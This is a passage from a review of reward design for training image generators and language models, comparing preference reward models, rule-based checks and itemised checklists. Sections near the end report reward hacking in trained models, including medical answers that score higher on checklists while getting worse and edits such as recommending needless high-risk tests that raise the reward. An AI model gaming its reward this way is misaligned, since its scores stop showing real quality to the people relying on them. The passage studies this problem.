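| PickScore, with penalty | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, rule-based training badly damaged the images. The rules rewarded an image for containing four giraffes, but not for making them look convincing, so nothing in the reward preserved image quality. With the penalty, the generator reached the same 0.95 on *GenEval* and kept nearly all of its original quality, although training took longer. Two preference-trained models scored its images higher than the base model's. A generator can therefore become more accurate on specifications with little loss of image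 quality, as long as something in the objective protects that quality.

PickScore protects appearance by itself, but without the penalty the generator converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. None of these four measures detects this problem. It arises because the ideal solution to the training objective weights images by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, only the images with the highest score keep any probability. Thousands of different images share the top score under the rules, but hardly any two tie under PickScore, so the generator can converge on one look.

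Over-optimisation can also make a generator violate the specification. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 500 steps, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person the prompt doesn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. People like pictures of people, so it is unsurprising that a reward trained on their choices makes this mistake.

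### Preferences collected for composition

One response is to keep using preferences but collect them specifically to teach composition. The main early attempt was *IterComp* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Three experts ranked images from six generators for each of 3,500 prompts, which gave 52,500 pairs. For 1,500 of the prompts, they judged mainly whether each attribute appeared on the right object. For another 1,000, they judged whether the objects were present and in the right positions, and for the last 1,000, whether the actions looked natural.

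Zhang and colleagues fitted a reward model to each of the three sets and used all three models to train SDXL, an older generator. They then repeated the process, adding the improved generator's images to the comparisons each time. The table compares the results with two methods that use general preferences. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on preference pairs without a reward model.

| Training | Average on T2I-CompBench |
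|---|---|
| None (SDXL) | 0.444 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.442 |
| ImageReward | 0.464 |
| *IterComp* | 0.555 |

General preferences hardly helped, while targeted ones raised the colour score from 0.64 to 0.80 and the position score from 0.20 to 0.32. ImageReward had trained on more than twice as many comparisons, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The test favours *IterComp* because the experts' prompts came from T2I-CompBench, although the generator trained on other prompts. *IterComp*'s reward models had also trained on images from much better generators than SDXL.

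Whether *IterComp* counts as whole-output preference is debatable. The experts compared complete images, but they knew which kind of requirement to look at, so the method is about halfway between an overall choice and a checklist. Its success supports the view that the instructions given to experts matter at least as much as the format of their feedback.

### The same training with seven rewards

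Feng et al. come closest to the ideal experiment. They trained four generators with RubricRL and six other rewards, changing only the reward for each generator. Two of the generators, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, start from noise. The other two build on the language models Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 and produce an image piece by piece, as a chatbot writes words. The training captions came from general image collections rather than *GenEval*, so no reward had a direct advantage on the test.

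In RubricRL, OpenAI's o4-mini generates criteria from the prompt several times, with the topics shuffled each time to avoid favouring whichever comes first. It then picks the ten most important criteria and gives each image a yes or no on each one. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. The table gives *GenEval* accuracy for five of the conditions. Of these rewards, only HPSv2 and UnifiedReward were trained on preferences.

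| Generator | Requirement | Before | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | UnifiedReward | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Counting | 71.3% | 72.2% | 65.0% | 70.9% | 85.6% |
| | Position | 77.5% | 76.3% | 65.5% | 67.5% | 82.8% |
| | Binding | 68.0% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 70.3% | 83.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Counting | 75.3% | 80.6% | 69.1% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| | Position | 69.0% | 72.5% | 63.3% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
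| | Binding | 59.0% | 67.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 79.8% |
| Phi-3 | Counting | 45.6% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| | Position | 72.0% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| | Binding | 58.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Counting | 25.0% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 24.7% |
| | Position | 35.8% | 38.3% | 38.8% | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| | Binding | 28.3% | 32.5% | 28.3% | 35.5% | 39.5% |

RubricRL scored highest in every comparison except counting with Qwen2.5. Training with HPSv2 lowered Qwen-Image's scores on all three requirements, including a 12-point drop on position. CLIPScore produced higher overall *GenEval* accuracy than HPSv2 with all four generators. HPSv2 is a CLIP model further trained on human preferences, so that training seems to have made it a worse reward for *GenEval*'s requirements.

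On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the preference rewards look much better. HPSv2 raised Qwen-Image's score from 82.4 to 85.3, close to RubricRL's 86.2. Most of that gain came from including the things the prompt mentions, a score that rose from 86.5 to 92.2. The attribute score fell slightly, from 88.7 to 87.9. This fits the caption tests, where the older preference models readily noticed extra or missing content. The pattern does not hold for FLUX, whose attribute score improved more with HPSv2 than with RubricRL.

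Two advantages could explain RubricRL's lead. It splits the prompt into criteria, and it uses a far more capable judge than CLIP. Asking o4-mini a single question about the whole prompt would have separated their effects, but Feng et al. did not do this. UnifiedReward, a modern vision-language model, still lowered Qwen-Image's position score by 10 points, so a better base model for the reward doesn't fix everything.

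Feng et al. attribute the counting failure with Qwen2.5 to o4-mini, which miscounts when a weak generator draws tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. But when they used the same judge to select among eight images from the untrained generator, counting accuracy rose from 25.0% to 37.5%, so its counts were evidently good enough to be useful. For selection, o4-mini wrote criteria for *GenEval*'s own prompts, whereas the training captions may rarely have asked for a particular number. That difference could explain more of the failure than miscounting does.

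### Criteria with weights from preferences

RubricRL gives all ten criteria the same weight, without evidence for that choice. AutoRubric-T2I gets its criteria and their weights from 256 human choices. Its criteria are the same for every prompt, so they describe in general terms how an image should match the request, without naming objects such as cups or bowls. Kao and colleagues allow only positive weights, because a negative weight would take points away from an image for meeting a criterion.

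They used the result to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, with Qwen3-VL-8B answering each criterion. TIIF and UniGenBench++ are two tests of how well generators follow instructions, and these are the scores for short prompts:

| Reward | TIIF, overall | Attributes | Relations | UniGenBench++, overall | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.3 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 61.0 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
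| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| Criteria from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Criteria from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 84.0 | 77.2 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

The criteria outperformed the reward model trained on the same source of preferences in all four overall comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. So a few hundred ordinary preference choices can improve a generator's training if the judge can already check images against criteria.

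Training with HPSv3 raised attribute scores by 5.5 points on TIIF but lowered them by 2.8 on UniGenBench++. No reward in the table changed relation scores on TIIF by more than about a point. General criteria may be too vague to improve relations, since a criterion like "the objects are where the prompt says" leaves the judge to work out which object belongs on which side.

Thirty annotators chose among four images for each of 20 prompts, one from the base model and three from generators trained with different rewards. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

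### A single score from graded mistakes

DeFlowCritic, the reward model that Khan and colleagues built, tests whether a single learned score can do as well as explicit rules. Its training data contain no preferences at all. GPT-Image-1.5 drew images for prompts about counts, colours, positions and binding, and the researchers threw out the 25% to 30% that were wrong or looked bad. That left 5,007 images for training. For each one, they wrote between four and seven faulty versions of the prompt and graded them by rule:

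| Change to the prompt | Score for the unchanged image |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One of two colours wrong, or the count off by one | 0.75 |
| Both colours wrong, the count off by two, or the relation wrong | 0.50 |
| One of two objects replaced, or the count off by three | 0.25 |
| Every object replaced | 0.00 |

The critic learns to predict these scores. If $y$ is the grade and $s$ the critic's score, the main part of its loss is

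$$-\big[y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\big]$$

which is smallest when $s = y$. A second term trains it to put the prompts for each image in the right order. When Khan and colleagues replaced the grades with a plain pass or fail, the critic still ranked the correct prompt first 95.9% of the time. But it ordered only 73.7% of prompt pairs correctly by severity, compared with 98.9% for the graded version. A generator that rarely gets everything right needs that ordering, because most of its images differ only in how wrong they are.

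Like CrossPairs, these data keep the image fixed and change the words. The critic builds on the generator's network, so it can score unfinished images during training without decoding them.

The table compares DeFlowCritic with two reward models that also score unfinished images but were trained on human preferences. All three were used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Reward model | Training data | *GenEval* | HPSv3 score |
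|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 55.3 | 8.29 |
| SLRM | 580,000 preference pairs | 68.9 | 9.89 |
| DINA-LRM | 800,000 preference pairs | 68.2 | 9.69 |
| DeFlowCritic | 5,007 images with graded prompts | 90.7 | 9.62 |

DeFlowCritic led by about 22 points on *GenEval* and nearly matched the others on appearance. Its graded mistakes follow *GenEval*'s categories and the generator trained on *GenEval*'s prompts, so this test favors it. The next table uses benchmarks that neither the critic nor the generator saw in training. Every run but one left out guidance and the drift penalty, which makes training about ten times faster.

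| Reward | *GenEval 2* | *T2I-CompBench++* | HPSv3 score on *GenEval 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.1 | 52.4 | 6.66 |
| *GenEval*'s rules, with guidance and penalty | 23.4 | 59.4 | 7.13 |
| *GenEval*'s rules | 22.7 | 58.6 | 4.45 |
| *GenEval*'s rules plus an aesthetic score | 12.5 | 55.2 | 6.89 |
| DeFlowCritic | 21.4 | 59.4 | 8.07 |

Here, training on the learned score teaches composition about as well as training on the rules. It does slightly worse on *GenEval 2* and equally well on *T2I-CompBench++*, and it produces better-looking images. So a generator can learn requirements from a single score, provided the labels contain them. The small differences are weak evidence because the gains are close and no runs were repeated.

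Adding an aesthetic reward to the rules lowered *GenEval 2* accuracy below that of the untrained generator, probably because a prettier picture could offset the reward lost on a missed requirement during training. Different weights might have helped, but Khan and colleagues report only this mixture.

DeFlowCritic kept the images attractive without an explicit reward for looks. When Khan and colleagues gave it only images that matched their prompts, it scored the GPT-Image-1.5 originals at 0.97 and the base model's images at 0.82. It had apparently learned to give higher scores to images that resembled its training examples, which happened to be attractive. With uglier examples, the same tendency could have made the images less attractive.

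For long prompts, selection is still competitive with training. Using DeFlowCritic to choose the most promising of eight unfinished images raised the untrained generator's *GenEval 2* score from 18.1 to 24.1, more than training with the same critic did. But selection requires extra computing for every image.

### Which requirements preferences moved

Ordinary preference rewards improved attribute binding most often. PickScore improved it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and HPSv2 improved it on FLUX.1-dev and Phi-3, but not on Qwen-Image or Qwen2.5. Counting scores rose by 14 points in one case and fell by 6 in others. DRM, a preference-trained reward model built from an image generator, raised counting scores even more, so the base model matters.

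Position scores barely changed in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and fell in both of the generators that Feng et al. trained from noise. They rose in the two built on language models, by up to 9.5 points with UnifiedReward. Those two were also trained with a different algorithm, so the type of generator may not explain the improvement. A reward that doesn't measure position won't preserve it, and other changes the reward causes in the image can make positioning worse.

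Targeted preferences did better. *IterComp* improved object positions when experts knew to judge them. Rewards from RubricRL, *GenEval*'s rules and DeFlowCritic also did better, and all three get their information about positions from something other than taste. These experiments don't establish how much of the advantage comes from splitting the prompt into requirements. Testing that would require training the same generator three separate times, with the same vision-language model as judge: once with the judge fitted to preferences, once with the judge answering a single question about the whole prompt, and once with the judge answering a question about each requirement.

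## Preferences and checklists in language-model training

A shop might ask a chatbot to describe a speaker in "three bullet points, each under ten words, none mentioning price". This is a compositional specification, and a fluent answer with four bullet points fails it. Developers also train chatbots on whole-output preferences, so text could have the same problems as images. But text researchers have an advantage because a few lines of code can check many requirements exactly.

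### What code can check

A program can accurately count the lines that begin with a bullet and the words in each line, once someone decides whether "battery-powered" is one word or two. The ban on mentioning price is harder to check. A program that searches for "price" would accept "cheaper than a night out" and reject "a priceless gift", so a person or a language model has to judge this requirement by what the words mean.

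*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which requirements a program should check. The model is instructed to choose a program only for requirements about syntax or format, and only if the program will be exactly right. A program can check whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for Arabic characters, but it isn't suitable for checking whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, because the plan could describe the exams in many ways. The sorting isn't perfect. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a garbled mixture of languages, while a judge using the same checklist gave it zero.

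### Reward models on precise instructions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether reward models notice a single violated requirement. Each of the test's 160 precise-instruction prompts includes one requirement that code can check, such as answering without the letter u. The reward model scores four responses, only one of which meets the requirement, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also checked by hand that meeting the requirement hadn't made the correct response worse in other ways.

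| Model | Precise instructions | Staying on topic | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 61.9% | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 41.9% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list did worse on precise instructions than on any other part of the benchmark. Preference training doesn't fully explain this, since Claude Opus 4 did about as badly as the older Skywork reward model, and the newer Skywork model came first, though only seven prompts ahead of Gemini. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current judges would probably do better.

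### Checklists against reward models

To build a checklist, Viswanathan and colleagues first collect responses of varying quality from four small models. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways a response could fail and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. Because the questions draw on actual responses, this method partly answers the objection that nobody can anticipate every fault. The researchers also add one question to every checklist, about whether the response stays on topic and has a suitable tone.

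The larger model scores a response from 0 to 100 on each question 25 times, and the method averages these scores. If a program also checks the question, the method averages the program's score, either 0 or 100, with the model's. The response's total is the weighted average over all questions, so a high score on one requirement can compensate for a low score on another. Averaging the program's score with the model's also allows compensation within a single requirement. For example, if a response must have exactly three bullet points but has four, the program gives it 0, but if the model wrongly gives it 80, it still scores 40 on that requirement.

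The training uses preference pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, writes two responses to each of 130,000 instructions from real users. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and label the higher-scoring response as preferred. They train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Diffusion-DPO adapts for images. The checklist therefore changes how the preferred response is chosen, but the data are still pairs of whole outputs.

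For comparison, they used two preference-trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred responses. In another run, they used the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, choosing responses based on 25 overall scores for each. Among the benchmarks, IFEval checks format requirements with code, FollowBench adds up to five constraints to a request, and InFoBench uses more open-ended requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

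| Who chose the preferred response | IFEval, all requirements met | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench, requirements met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 70.4% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
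| Judge and programs with a checklist | 72.6% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 36.2% |

Both reward models made the chatbot worse at meeting every requirement on IFEval and FollowBench but improved its InFoBench scores. Skywork's choices also produced by far the best AlpacaEval score. Training Qwen-Image with HPSv2 had similarly mixed results.

The checklist was the only signal that didn't lower any of these scores. It raised the IFEval score by only a tenth of a point, or by 2.3 points under a looser rule that cleans up responses before checking them. It helped more with longer specifications. On FollowBench, it raised the share of fully correct responses from 87.4% to 88.6% with one constraint and from 54.4% to 61.8% with five.

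The same judge did worse without a checklist, so its size can't explain the result. But the checklist changed several things at once: it listed the requirements, had the judge score them separately, and added the programs. It is unclear what the programs contributed. Removing them lowered accuracy on FollowBench's content constraints from 66.4% to 55.2% but raised accuracy on its format constraints from 64.0% to 68.7%, which is odd because the programs check format.

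### Training on constraints that code can check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models using code alone to check constraints. They worried that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint without learning to follow instructions in general. Some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. On the researchers' new benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 other types, leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. IFEval's rules still graded responses correctly, unlike *GenEval*'s ageing detector, but a high score was no longer strong evidence that a model could follow other types of constraint.

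The researchers used GRPO to train on ordinary prompts with added constraints, drawn from IFEval's types and 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which means that much of the skill transferred to unseen types. The gains varied a lot by type, with accuracy on IFBench rising from 7.0% to 48.1% for constraints about words but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for counting constraints.

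Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. The coloured-shapes image generator also benefited from training on complex scenes.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared preference pairs with direct rewards, using the same prompts and programs. In each pair, the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. From the same starting model, DPO on these pairs reached 79.7% on IFEval, and GRPO with direct rewards reached 89.7%. The difference on IFBench was small, with DPO at 29.3% and GRPO at 30.6%.

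The pairs contained the right information, but they came from five other models, while GRPO scores responses that the model in training has just written. They were also scarce for long specifications, because a pair needs at least one fully correct response. The five models gave fully correct responses to only 6% to 26% of prompts, and of the fully correct cases, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five.

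GRPO faces a similar shortage if it rewards only fully correct responses. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) avoids this by rewriting the instruction. If a response has three short bullet points but mentions the price, the method deletes the ban on mentioning the price and trains on the response as a correct answer to the shorter request. Like CrossPairs and DeFlowCritic, it keeps the output and changes the prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, keeps the all-or-nothing reward. It used 14,000 prompts whose responses Python can check, and the reward was still rising when the run ended, so an all-or-nothing reward can work when the model succeeds often enough.

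Partial credit can also raise the number of fully correct responses. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria, using a language model's score for each criterion. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the true gain may be smaller.

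A reward based only on constraints does not measure how well a response meets the rest of the request. After rule-based training, the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In a further run, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference-trained reward model, but applied it only to responses that had earned some reward from the rules. Such a response gained 1 point if its preference score was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, while IFEval reached 86.1% and IFBench only 30%. The preference reward protected the general quality of the answers, but the model showed much less transfer to new constraints, which may be partly due to the run's length and settings.

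### One grade or many

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training models with itemised checklist scores and with a single overall grade. For the itemised score, a judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the answers are combined in a weighted average. For the overall grade, the judge sees all the criteria and gives one grade from 1 to 10. They tested the trained models on medical conversations from HealthBench, which scores responses against criteria from doctors, and on multiple-choice science questions. The overall grade gave the best results.

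Listing the criteria made a large difference, though. The trained model scored 23.9% on HealthBench when GPT-4o-mini graded responses without a checklist, and 35.9% when it had one. Part of that gain came from reference answers that a stronger model used to write the criteria, but the score was still 32.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the checklists itself without reference answers. Spelling out the requirements evidently helped the judge, even when it didn't score them one at a time. HealthBench itself grades by criteria, which may favour this kind of training.

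*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a stricter test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions several times with the same criteria, judge and training method, changing only how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. They measured coverage, which is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each case, and appropriateness, which uses separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the response states an urgent referral clearly.

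| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then a weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, each group counting only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The single grade beat the itemised sum on both measures. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them were met achieved most of the same improvement, which suggests that the problem was adding up separate credits, not making separate checks. All three rewards still left the model's answers less appropriate than before training. The single grade also did better in general dialogue, but in science neither it nor the grouping recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost with the itemised sum. The science criteria include things like full derivations, and the researchers think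 a long list of these overburdens the judge.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison for another medical model. After 200 training steps, the version trained with itemised scoring scored 68.3 on HealthBench Professional, and the version trained with a single grade scored 64.1. The itemised version's answers were about twice as long. With scores adjusted for length, the single-grade version led by 53.5 to 44.6, and the developers chose the single grade.

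One result points the other way. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare pairs of responses on one criterion at a time and introduced a new criterion every 100 steps. The trained model's stories beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% after training with one grade for the whole checklist. The two training methods differed in three ways, so the result doesn't isolate the value of separate scoring, but it does show that comparisons can work well when the judge is told which quality to compare.

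Results are also mixed when judges only evaluate finished answers. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four judges decided whether a reference text supported an answer. On one dataset, judging the answer as a whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate than judging its parts separately. On another, judging the parts was at least as accurate for every judge. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that changing how fixed verdicts on individual criteria were weighted and combined did not consistently improve evaluation, though the combining rule may matter more in training.

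Separate scoring can also help for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score each criterion in two ways, as true or false and on a scale from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judges, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate than the true-or-false ones but produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that finer scores leave fewer ties for GRPO.

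The medical results apply only partly to specifications like the shop's. A medical checklist includes optional details, and an answer that covers more of them isn't necessarily better. The shop's three requirements are all compulsory, and once a response meets them, adding more brings no further reward. An itemised reward is therefore less likely to encourage padding. However, a judge given the whole list can still miss an eleven-word bullet that a program would catch.

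### How text differs from images

People can read a bullet list a few words at a time and return to any line, so they don't face the same perceptual problem as people glancing at a picture. But they may still not bother to count. Someone comparing two product descriptions is unlikely to notice that one bullet has ten words instead of nine. Whole-output preferences can therefore miss exact limits in text too, although code can easily supply the missing label.

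Failures are also less evenly spread across responses than in *GenEval 2*. On FollowBench prompts with five constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 79.0% of individual constraints before the checklist training. If errors were independent, 31% of its responses would have been fully correct, but 54.4% were. The responses that failed broke 2.3 of the five constraints on average. Some requests may be harder than others, and the automatic judge's verdicts on the same response may be correlated. If the pattern is real, failures should be easier to catch with an overall judgment here than with images, because a response that breaks several constraints is easier to spot than one that breaks a single constraint.

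Binding errors are a less common problem in text, partly because a phrase like "the red cups" puts the adjective next to its noun. The closest equivalent is applying a rule to the wrong part of a response, such as keeping the last bullet under ten words when the limit was for the first. *LIFT* (2026) tests such scoped constraints, whereas IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response. A model can therefore do well on IFBench without learning to apply each rule to the right part of a response.

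## How separate checks go wrong

A developer who trains on separate checks needs a list that contains every requirement and a judge that correctly decides whether each one is met. Both fail fairly often, and training can turn an occasional failure into a regular one.

### Requirements that never reach the list

The best measurements of omitted checks come from *EPIC*, which turns a prompt into a fixed list of checks and regenerates or edits the image until it passes. Its developers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each list with the prompt. The lists were complete for 97.6% of *GenEval 2*'s templated prompts, but for only 73.5% of the 200 more varied prompts in DrawBench.

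Of the 19 incomplete *GenEval 2* lists, 15 left out an action and four attached a relation to the wrong objects. A checklist can therefore contain a binding error before anyone looks at an image. The DrawBench lists mostly left out poses, styles, who was doing what to whom, and the overall composition. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to write the lists raised completeness to 82%, but the same model then graded those lists.

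Tests built from templates therefore make separate checks look better than they are on ordinary requests. *EPIC* doubled its generator's score on *GenEval 2*. But when people compared its DrawBench images with those from the plain generator, they preferred *EPIC* for matching the prompt only 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, and the difference was not statistically significant. The plain generator already did well on DrawBench, so incomplete lists may explain only part of the weaker result there.

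One remedy is to have a second model check the list. In *FolioWeaver* (2026), one model writes the questions and another audits them for missing requirements, duplicates and attributes attached to the wrong object, before either sees an image. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists for language models before training starts. Ban and colleagues used 182,000 questions about what their 10,000 training prompts asked for, and nobody audited the questions by hand. I think adding the whole prompt as one more question would be a sensible safeguard, since that wording can't leave anything out.

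### A question about one cup still needs binding

A judge answering "Are the cups red?" has to find the cups and check their colour, not the bowl's. If it confuses the two objects, splitting the prompt has only moved the binding problem from the reward model to the judge.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how such mistakes happen inside Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it grids of coloured shapes with a caption that described every shape but one, and had it complete the caption. The model first computed where the missing shape was, then used that position to retrieve the shape's colour and form. In a related task, they swapped the model's internal position signals for two objects, and it named the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

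The position signal was weaker when objects shared features. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers replaced the weak signal with an average taken from images whose objects were more distinct:

| Objects in the grid | More distinct objects | Objects sharing features | Sharing features, position signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor spatial indexing causes a good part of the errors. A judge should have little trouble checking for two cups and a bowl. A prompt for six green rabbits behind a black violin is more worrying, because generators and judges both make more mistakes in crowded scenes.

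Another possible cause is that the image representation doesn't contain the binding at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a way to measure this:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $O$ lists which combinations of features are present, such as a red square or a blue circle, and $Z$ is the model's representation of the image. $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about those combinations before reading the representation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The test images contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, which gave 39.9 bits of uncertainty. In the vision model DINOv2, the single vector that summarises an image removed 19.4 bits of that uncertainty, or 48.5%. The full set of vectors for different parts of the image removed 92.2%.

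CLIP learns by comparing summaries of images with captions, while vision-language models usually receive the full set of image vectors. This may help explain why reward models built on CLIP are poor at binding, although the comparison used a different vision model. A modern judge probably has most of the information it needs, but the measure shows only that a separate program can extract the binding. The judge may still fail to use it.

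People handle crowded scenes by attending to one object at a time, and a judge can learn to do something similar. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer directly. Both learned to count up to 10 objects. When there were 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts, while the pointing version still counted well. But on real photographs, both versions struggled even with numbers they had trained on. The method also needs example pointing sequences for each task, which would be hard to produce for every kind of request.

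A more common remedy is to train the judge on hard negatives, wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested what three older models learned from this. The table gives their accuracy on spatial questions from an independent benchmark:

| Model | Before | Trained on all question types | Trained on everything except spatial questions |
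|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 66.1% |

The models got better at spatial questions mostly when they were trained on spatial questions. The gain also depended on the format, and was at most about 3 points when the models judged statements as true or false. Training made LLaVA-1.5 more inclined to say "yes" when asked whether an object was present. The small true-or-false gain and the tendency to say "yes" are both problems for checklists, which consist mostly of yes-or-no questions. A judge that says "yes" too readily will mark requirements as met when they were violated.

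Chodavarapu also found that six models answered 66% to 95% of one set of questions correctly when shown a plain grey image. The questions asked which object is part of or worn by another, so models could use general knowledge to rule out answers such as "the pants are wearing the man". A high score is therefore weak evidence that the judge can check an image, unless someone has also tried the questions without the image.

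### Wrong verdicts in practice

*GenEval*'s ageing object detector shows that a checker can reject many correct images. *EPIC* used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its system's images that the detector had rejected, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) correct. These included 75 of 90 images for prompts with two coloured objects, 35 of 41 for counts and 32 of 36 for positions. In one case the detector had missed a backpack. The audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't give the detector's overall error rate, and GPT-5.5 may have wrongly accepted some of them.

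*EPIC*'s own checker uses newer tools but is still too strict. GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 1,000 of its decisions without seeing the checker's answers:

| Kind of check | Passes that were correct | Satisfied requirements that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 98.5% | 51.0% |
| Spatial relation | 94.3% | 57.9% |
| Exact count | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| Action or role | 80.9% | 36.7% |
| All checks | 91.7% | 61.8% |

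Requiring an image to pass every check magnifies these errors. If each satisfied requirement had a 61.8% chance of passing, independently of the others, a correct image with six requirements would pass all six checks only 6% of the time. The real figure is probably much higher, because errors on the same image tend to occur together and because *EPIC* stops when an image passes, so images it wrongly rejects contribute more decisions to the sample. Still, requiring every check to pass takes a more accurate judge than averaging the answers does. A wrong rejection mostly wastes computing in a search like *EPIC*'s, but in training it steers the generator away from a correct image.

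For simple scenes, a developer can avoid learned judges. Li and colleagues checked their coloured shapes with short Python programs that read the pixels. The programs couldn't recognise an object such as a cup, but training the generator with them also helped it follow ordinary prompts.

### Higher checklist scores, worse answers

Even a judge that applies a checklist correctly can reward worse answers if the checklist is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a trained language model's answers to medical questions with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The checklist had left out qualities such as precision, relevance and brevity, and the trained model had become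 worse at them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how this happens. To find out why training on an itemised sum had made medical answers less appropriate, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how each edit changed the reward:

| Edit | Change in the itemised reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
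| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

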